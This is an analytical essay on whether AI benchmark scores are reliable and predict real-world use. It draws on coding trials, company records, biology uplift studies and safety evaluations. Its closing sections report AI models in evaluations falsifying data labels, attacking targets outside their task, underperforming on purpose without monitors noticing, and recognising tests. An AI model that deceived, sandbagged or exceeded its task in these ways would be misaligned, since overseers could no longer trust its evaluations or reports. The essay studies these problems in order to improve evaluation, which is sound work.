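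These findings may not carry over to current leading models, which would get nearly full marks on WinoGrande. None of the 23 models tested is newer than 2024. For each question, a program picked the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, after adjusting for length, so the models never wrote an answer. This makes the comparison uniform, but people use models by reading what they write. Several of the outside tasks also have so few items that chance in which items were chosen could have hidden a real relation.

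### Noise puts a ceiling on the correlation

The effect of that luck is easy to calculate if reliability is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the task)

Two tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at no more than about 0.75 on average (the square root of 0.8 × 0.7), even if they measured exactly the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.5 between them would therefore suggest a true correlation of about 0.67.

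CEI has only 31 items, so a model's score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points. If the models' real scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the task's reliability would be 10² / (10² + 9²), or 0.55. Even a perfect predictor of the real scores would then correlate with the measured scores at only about 0.74. Some of the failure to predict CEI may come from its small number of items.

Paraphrasing probably changed what WinoWhat measures, which would explain its weak correlation with False Beliefs. Noise is a less likely explanation. False Beliefs seems fairly reliable, since its correlation with WinoGrande is 0.883. For noise in WinoWhat alone to lower the correlation from 0.883 to 0.351, WinoWhat's reliability would have to be about 0.16. With about 1,000 items, its reliability would be that low only if the models' real scores had a standard deviation of less than one point.

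An evaluator should estimate the reliability of two versions of a test before comparing how well they predict performance on other tasks. A revision with twice as many items may predict better only because its scores are less noisy, and heavy filtering may have the opposite effect simply by shortening the test.

### How little a few models can show

Random variation in which models take part also matters. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r from n models, statisticians first convert it to another scale:

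z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.5 and 23 models, Fisher's z is 0.549 with a standard error of 0.224, which gives a 95% confidence interval for r of 0.11 to 0.76. If the true correlation were 0.11, the test would be nearly useless for choosing a model, while 0.76 is about as high as the correlation between two fairly reliable tests can be. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of 0.5 would take about 220 models. These figures are too optimistic for most studies, because models from the same family are not independent.

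By this formula, the range is 0.74 to 0.95 for WinoGrande and False Beliefs and −0.07 to 0.67 for WinoWhat and False Beliefs, so the difference is large enough to notice even with 23 models. But it is the most striking of 32 comparisons (four pairs of tests and eight tasks), and a difference picked out this way is usually larger than the real one.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the original version of their test, *GDPval*, from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) asked whether a much cheaper test could predict GDPval results. They had a language model play workers in 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and write 50 requests for each. They estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 in total to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

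Scores on the cheap tests had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation. Wan and colleagues also checked incremental validity, using existing capability tests as rival predictors. Their own tests did as well or better in most comparisons, and seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. But the study included only ten models, so a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces some of the noise, but it doesn't make up for the small number of models, because the same ten appear in every occupation.

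The evidence for one forecasting test comes from an even smaller comparison. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models predict events in a computer strategy game and compared their overall scores with leaderboards for forecasting real events. The correlations ran from 0.79 to 0.95, but each rests on only four to six models. With four models, even a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to almost 1. Pooling the leaderboards gave a correlation of 0.73, and a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

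Li and colleagues conclude that their game's score tracks forecasting ability in particular, because it agrees more closely with the forecasting leaderboards than with the Artificial Analysis index, with which it correlates at 0.76. The pooled figure of 0.73 is lower than that, so it doesn't support their conclusion. The comparison also doesn't show whether the game helps users choose a forecaster. If the general index predicted forecasting results just as well on the same models, users wouldn't need the game for this, however weakly its scores correlated with the index.

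### Why almost any two tests correlate

Suppose that larger models do better on two tests, and that the tests have nothing else in common. If size explains half the variation in scores on each test, the scores will correlate at 0.5, and if it explains 80%, at 0.8. Among models of the same size, the correlation will be zero. A researcher can therefore get a higher correlation just by adding very small and very large models.

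Kearns measured how much model size contributes to the correlation between task scores in 4,395 open models, which ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. The average correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks was 0.64. Removing the part of each score that size could predict lowered the average to 0.48. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous names and 12% on a logic puzzle about liars.

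The remaining 0.48 shows that the tasks had more in common than size. When Kearns predicted scores on hidden tasks, a formula based on size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. The two methods that used results from the other tasks had errors of 1.16 and 1.47, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

Comparing only the five best models can also be a mistake, because most tests will correlate weakly when there is little real difference between the models. A correlation should come from models as varied as those the user is choosing among. A correlation across models of all sizes can be very misleading for a company choosing among three leading models.

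### Do tests of paid work measure something of their own?

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that a general score misses. Because the sizes of leading closed models are mostly unknown, Zhu used release date to control for general progress. The scores came from twelve tests on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Four of the tests were economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The leaderboard had complete results for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

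Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and applied two kinds of test. The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks vary together in a way that the other benchmarks do not share. It breaks the variation in the twelve sets of scores into dimensions and keeps a dimension only if it is larger than random data would produce. The first dimension had a size of 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data, and the second had a size of 0.91, compared with 1.57. Only the first dimension met this criterion, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

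Release date explains about half of the variation in that dimension. To see how far the dimension would shrink without this common trend, Zhu split the shared variation into three factors. The largest held 74.5% before adjustment for release date and 59.6% afterwards. This drop of 14.9 points fell just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set, and Zhu reported it as a failure. The narrow miss means little because the interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Zhu also discloses that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results.

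In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once using their average and once using three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variation and the three factors explained 80.8%, so by this test a single general score misses some predictive information. With each benchmark's standard deviation set to 1, using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and the typical error by about 9%, from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations.

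The two tests give different results because they require different amounts of evidence. With only 96 configurations, random data produce fairly large dimensions, and a real but small second dimension cannot exceed them. That dimension can still slightly improve predictions for most models, which is enough for the predictive test to detect it.

The predictive result gives limited support to economic benchmarks. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048) than for the economic ones. Scores on this leaderboard therefore seem to reflect more than one ability, but the result doesn't show that tests of paid work are special. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three as predictors, so the result can't show what would be lost if the leaderboard dropped all four. The improvement also depended on the statistical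 method. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors made predictions worse, by 0.23 and 0.18, though Zhu gives these methods less weight because their errors were larger overall.

Zhu recommends that makers of new benchmarks report both tests. A benchmark that fails both is probably measuring the same general progress as existing ones. Makers should also check reliability, because scores that other benchmarks cannot predict may reflect a new ability or just noise.

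### Predicting hundreds of scores from a few

If benchmarks overlap this much, a few results should predict many others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging evaluation methods by how accurately they predict performance on unseen tasks for a given cost.

Researchers collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each trial, they used 55 models to estimate the items' properties, with a form of item response theory that allows for several abilities. They then gave each of the other ten models 16 items, choosing every item based on the model's earlier answers. Those 16 answers predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error fell below 6 points. Choosing items that used few tokens as well as being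 informative cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports similar accuracy with published scores. Its table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. The method predicted scores for 27 newly released models using five known scores and only data from before each model's release. Half of its predictions were within 4.83 points of the real score.

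A model's results on one test can predict which questions it will answer correctly on another test of the same subject. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models from one mathematics benchmark and predicted which questions they would solve on another. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the method assigned the solved question a higher chance of success 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the pair of benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%.

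These results are more encouraging than those of Gevers and Daelemans, but the prediction problems were easier. Krumdick and colleagues divided the models at random, so the 55 models that the method already had data on could include some from the same family as the model being predicted. Their main analysis also excludes reasoning models. An average error in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the models differ. If all models score between 60% and 70% on a task, predicting 65% for each gives an error of at most 5 points but doesn't show which model is better.

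An error of about 5 points is small enough to place a new model roughly among existing ones, but too large for choosing between leading models, which often differ by less. The predicted tasks are also benchmarks, so a model that is unusually good at answering test questions would do well on them as well as on the items used to make the prediction.

### Does a revision have to improve prediction?

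Gevers and Daelemans argue that the makers of a revised test should show that it predicts performance on other tasks better than the old version did and adds information beyond general ability. They don't think cleaner items are enough. Most people use a commonsense test to choose a model or to draw conclusions about its abilities, so a revision that changes neither the choice nor the conclusions doesn't help them. It also makes old scores incomparable with new ones. WinoWhat is harder to judge than the filtered tests because it changed the ranking of models, but there is no sign that the new ranking is more useful.

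A counterargument is that correlations ignore the level of the scores. If wrong answer keys lower every model's score by 20 points, fixing them changes no ranking and no correlation. But as with FrontierMath, the repaired test gives a much better estimate of the share of problems a model can solve. The level matters most when a developer has promised to act once a score passes a threshold.

A flawed test can also predict well because of its flaws. Suppose larger models have memorized more of WinoGrande's sentences and are also better at False Beliefs. Memorization would then raise the correlation between scores on the two, and paraphrasing the sentences would lower it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would produce the pattern that Gevers and Daelemans found. The old test could also easily lose its advantage, because a developer could raise a model's WinoGrande score by training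 it on the sentences, without improving it at other tasks.

Studies of this size also miss real improvements. Suppose a revision raises a test's correlation with an outside task from 0.5 to 0.6, and the old and new forms correlate with each other at 0.95. With 23 models, a standard significance test would miss the improvement more than half the time. Failure to find a gain in a small study is therefore a poor reason to reject a revision.

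The evidence a revision needs should depend on what its makers claim. Correcting a wrong answer key involves only the claim that the new score counts correct answers more accurately, which an expert can confirm by reading the items. But if they rewrite a test and present it as a better measure of commonsense, they are making a claim about how models will perform on other tasks. That claim needs evidence from such tasks, which WinoWhat doesn't yet have.

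## Do test scores agree with what happens in real use?

In early 2025, the best AI models could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without human help, according to METR (2026). Yet in a randomized trial METR ran in the same months, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when allowed to use AI. Both figures can be right because the test measures what a model does alone on problems that someone has already solved, while the trial measured how long people took to work on their own problems.

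Whether a test agrees with real use therefore depends on which outcome someone compares it with. Researchers have used four main kinds:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance of finished work | Whether work that passes a test meets a professional's standard | Nobody puts the work to use |
| Randomized trials | Whether access to AI caused a change in speed or success | Small and slow, and people can refuse to take part |
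| Company records | How output changed in ordinary work over months or years | AI use isn't random, and the counts may not track value |
| Market-level results | Whether more products reach users | Many other causes, and no link to a particular model |

The order of the table is also roughly the order of usefulness for judging a test. Experts can review the same solutions that the test scored, so any disagreement must come from how the solutions were judged. Trials add the people who use the model, company records add colleagues and targets, and markets add customers, any of which could explain a disagreement. The order is reversed for a government that wants to know whether AI is making its economy more productive.

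### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The pull requests came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for more work, without knowing which changes came from AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the pass rate on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged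 its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. When METR counted every change that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models still scored only about half as high as on the automated tests, so the maintainers' strictness about finishing touches does not explain the gap.

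METR assumed that maintainers would reject whatever the tests rejected. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. But when the maintainers reviewed solutions to 27 issues that had failed the tests, they found a valid solution to only one of the issues.

The study also shows how the choice of judge affects the ranking of models. METR calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts:

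| Model | 50% horizon by automated tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. These horizons are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. Five models are also too few to establish how well the two rankings agree. The rank correlation is about 0.46, but by the usual formula the true value could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.95.

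METR's result is evidence against assuming that a model with 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review.

Records of real merges might have agreed with the test much better, because real reviewers are often less careful than METR's. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most AI-assisted pull requests are closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

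### Two trials with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, worked with 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. They measured the effect as

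S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%.

Earlier field studies had found gains of 14 to 51%, but they counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise these counts without more work getting done, for instance by making code wordier. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before deciding which would allow AI. They found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines. They warn that AI might well speed up work on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

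METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that task time changed by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a time saving, but neither interval rules out a slowdown.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The time spent on tasks was also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, or ran several agents at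 once.

The missing tasks can hide time that AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for 30% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 15% of the total time. But if the developer submits only tasks from the other 70%, the trial will find no effect. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the real gain.

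Some of this selection also occurred in the first trial. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which each developer uses AI either for everything or not at all. The second design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would discourage even more of those who depend on AI from taking part, and it needs more participants to detect the same effect. Trials will also get more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to be paid to do every task the slow way, without AI.

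Surveys avoid these problems by asking people how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people save time on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points, so validating a test against either kind of self-report would be unwise.

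### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

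That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18% over the whole period, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

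When a company sets a target for a number, its staff may find ways to raise the number without doing more useful work. Here the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so staff apparently did not just split their work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers undid earlier changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain. Counts of merged pull requests from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not quite comparable.

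The gain also depended on the age of the code. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. This makes the slowdown in METR's first trial less puzzling, because that trial used projects that were ten years old on average.

These records can't be used to check whether a test ranks models correctly, because they don't show which model a developer was using. He et al. tried to estimate the effects of three model releases from their dates. As a check, they added an invented release in August 2025, a month with no launch, and its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases. Output was rising throughout the period, so almost any date would have seemed to mark an improvement.

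### From commits to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were using it privately. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

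| Measure of output | Output with AI relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found a much larger gain when they counted commits, which rose by 180%, than when they counted releases, which rose by only 30%. Differences between the coding studies could come from their participants, dates or methods, but the figures in this table all come from a single study with a single method.

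Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They describe each stage of production with a formula that combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. For their estimate of how easily one can replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), and with equal weights assumed here for simplicity, it becomes

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

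If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without more human effort raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. A coding test could correctly record a huge improvement in writing code while the number of finished products hardly changes.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%, an even smaller market-level effect.

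Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers' output has more than doubled, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was then. The number of lines per commit rose about sixfold in the GitHub figures, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

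Someone who validated a coding test against commits would conclude that rising scores reflect large gains in real work. They would find modest gains if they used releases instead, and none if they used app usage. Because the conclusion depends on the outcome chosen, the test's makers should say which outcome the scores are meant to predict before they look at the data.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

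Results on written biology tests have raised alarm about AI's ability to help people with dangerous work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and reports an experiment in which people with little experience of biology had up to 13 hours to answer questions from eight sets of tasks. Those with access to AI models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI users also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

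*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same generation of models in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

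The main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks after the trial. The model estimated that participants with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit, but the model gives an 85.5% probability that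 AI helped at least somewhat. Participants with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The largest possible ratio depends on how well people do without AI, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't show that the written tests overstated the benefit threefold. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. The main endpoint allows a fairer comparison because so few of the internet group reached it. The 95% interval for its ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fourfold gain like the one on the written questions is very unlikely, though a doubling is still possible.

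### Outcomes that arrive late

The biology trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and GPT-5 was available to participants for only the last two weeks. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which no one in the trial had used. On version 1.1 of METR's test, the leading models' time horizons doubled every 131 days. At that rate, they would have grown about 3.5-fold between the first session and publication. That trend is for software tasks, and progress in biology may have been faster or slower.

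Tests can also go out of date during such a delay. METR's study of maintainers appeared in March 2026, the month after OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. The study remains useful for interpreting old scores, but anyone who has moved to a newer coding test needs new evidence. Even results that are published quickly can soon go out of date. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial on LessWrong, in the month of its release, thought it would be a mistake to cite the trial another three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

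A validation on old models applies to new ones only under certain assumptions. Suppose that among models scoring between 30% and 65% on a coding test, every extra 10 points came with five more mergeable changes per hundred tasks. To apply this to a new model that scores 85%, a company has to assume that the relation continues above 65%, where nobody has checked it, and that the model earned its score in the same way as the old ones, not by training on similar tasks. The company also has to use the new model much as people used the old ones, which is doubtful if its programmers have gone from accepting suggestions to supervising several agents. Finally, other limits on how much work gets merged must have the same effect as before. If the new model produces so much code that reviewers can't keep up, a better score may bring no more merged work.

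METR's maintainer study suggests how badly a simple conversion can fail. The horizon measured by automated tests was twice the horizon measured by maintainers' judgments for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 20 times as long for GPT-5. Many of these horizons are only a few minutes long, so chance and rounding account for some of the variation. But applying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratio to GPT-5's test result would have predicted a maintainer horizon of about 20 minutes instead of 2.

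The gap between test scores and real use can shrink while its cause remains. SWE-bench's tests don't check whether code follows a project's style, so passing them isn't evidence of good style for any model, however new. A future model might write code clean enough that nearly every passing solution could be merged, but the tests couldn't show that.

Positive findings also carry over to later models better than negative ones. If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices in the laboratory, we could reasonably expect stronger successors to help at least as much, provided people could use them as freely. The trial found no clear benefit, but later models may still provide one. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for leading models. Their trial is good evidence that written tests overstated what novices could do with AI in mid-2025, but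 weak evidence that novices with a current model would do no better.

Researchers can reduce the delay by combining slow and fast measures. Maintainers can judge a new model's code without waiting months for a trial, and an occasional trial could check whether their verdicts still predict how much time developers save. Keeping something constant between trials also makes them easier to compare. METR's ten returning developers link its trials much as an anchor model links two versions of a test. The estimated effect of AI on their speed went from a slowdown to an 18% speedup, though reluctance to work without AI affected these developers too.

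### What a mismatch can mean

A high test score may correctly measure a model's ability even when people get little from using the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often did better than novices using them, so even on written questions people didn't get everything the models could offer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Video may teach sterile technique better than text does. But difficulty with prompting can't be the whole explanation, because the novices in the written study still gained a great deal. Participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were also no more successful at growing cells.

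Reviewing and correcting a model's output can also use up the time it saves. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Many said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The slowdown shows that SWE-bench Verified scores are a poor guide to the time an expert will save. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because the benchmark doesn't measure how long an expert takes to check a model's work.

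The measure of real-world outcomes can also be flawed. The main endpoint in the biology trial was so hard to reach that nine people decided the result. At the software company, pull requests were both the measure of success and the official target, so a test's agreement or disagreement with the company's counts would be only weak evidence about the quality of the test.

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The maintainer study did this best. Two judges assessed the same code, so neither the users nor their way of working could explain the gap, and the test could no longer be read as a measure of mergeable work. A similar experiment in biology could give the models' written advice to trained laboratory workers. If they succeeded, the novices' inexperience would probably explain the disappointing results.

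The models seem to have contributed to participants' failures in assembling DNA. In the chat records, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their scores on a benchmark of DNA-assembly problems. If experts also failed when they followed the same advice, the benchmark's developers would have to explain what its scores had left out.

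## How can a safety test be judged when the harm it looks for is rare or hidden?

In the biology trial, researchers could count how many novices finished the laboratory tasks. They can't check a test of whether an AI agent would attack a hospital's computers by counting attacks, because the test is meant to help prevent them. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A developer that gets a worrying result will usually retrain the model or restrict access to it. If no attack follows, that could be because the result was a false alarm or because the developer prevented a real attack. Consistent results don't show that the test works, because a test that never records a failure may be missing every one.

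### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one failure in a million, an evaluator needs about three million clean runs. Even then, a model used ten million times a day could fail ten times a day.

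The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same scenario are not. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, the limit could be as high as 10%.

The runs also have to resemble the uses people care about, and more runs can't make up for a lack of realism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs put the upper limit on the falsification rate at 0.015%, but the rate without the explanation was 0.17%, about 11 times as high. Another million clean runs with the explanation would have lowered the limit, but it still wouldn't have applied to ordinary prompts.

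The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that wording had an even larger effect. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

### When a danger test can no longer rule anything out

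A low score on a test of dangerous capability can be reassuring, since a model that can't exploit known security flaws probably can't find and exploit unknown ones. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the real task may be much harder than the test. Once models approach full marks, the test can neither rule out the danger nor confirm it. Scores can rise quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's best score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

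OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra had these abilities, but preliminary results and expert assessments were strong enough that it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

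OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. These attacks were much closer to the definition of Critical than the ExploitBench score was, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

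The new 20-item test was useful for detecting ability but would have been a weak basis for ruling it out, because a model that failed all 20 items could still have a true success rate of up to 14%. A low score is also reassuring only if the model tried to succeed. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

A safety test can saturate, giving two models the same perfect score even when one behaves worse in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had drawn bad responses from earlier models. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 produced any extremist content on this test, but in real ChatGPT conversations the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The researchers calculated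 a 17.9-fold increase, which is a rough figure because such low rates are hard to estimate.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI says it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In one experimental training run, Apollo Research and OpenAI saw its rate rise from 2% to 20.6%. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the second-highest setting.

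These rates come from what models write in their reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked afterwards, classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions how someone will grade or monitor it | 62–76% | 0.12% |
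| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

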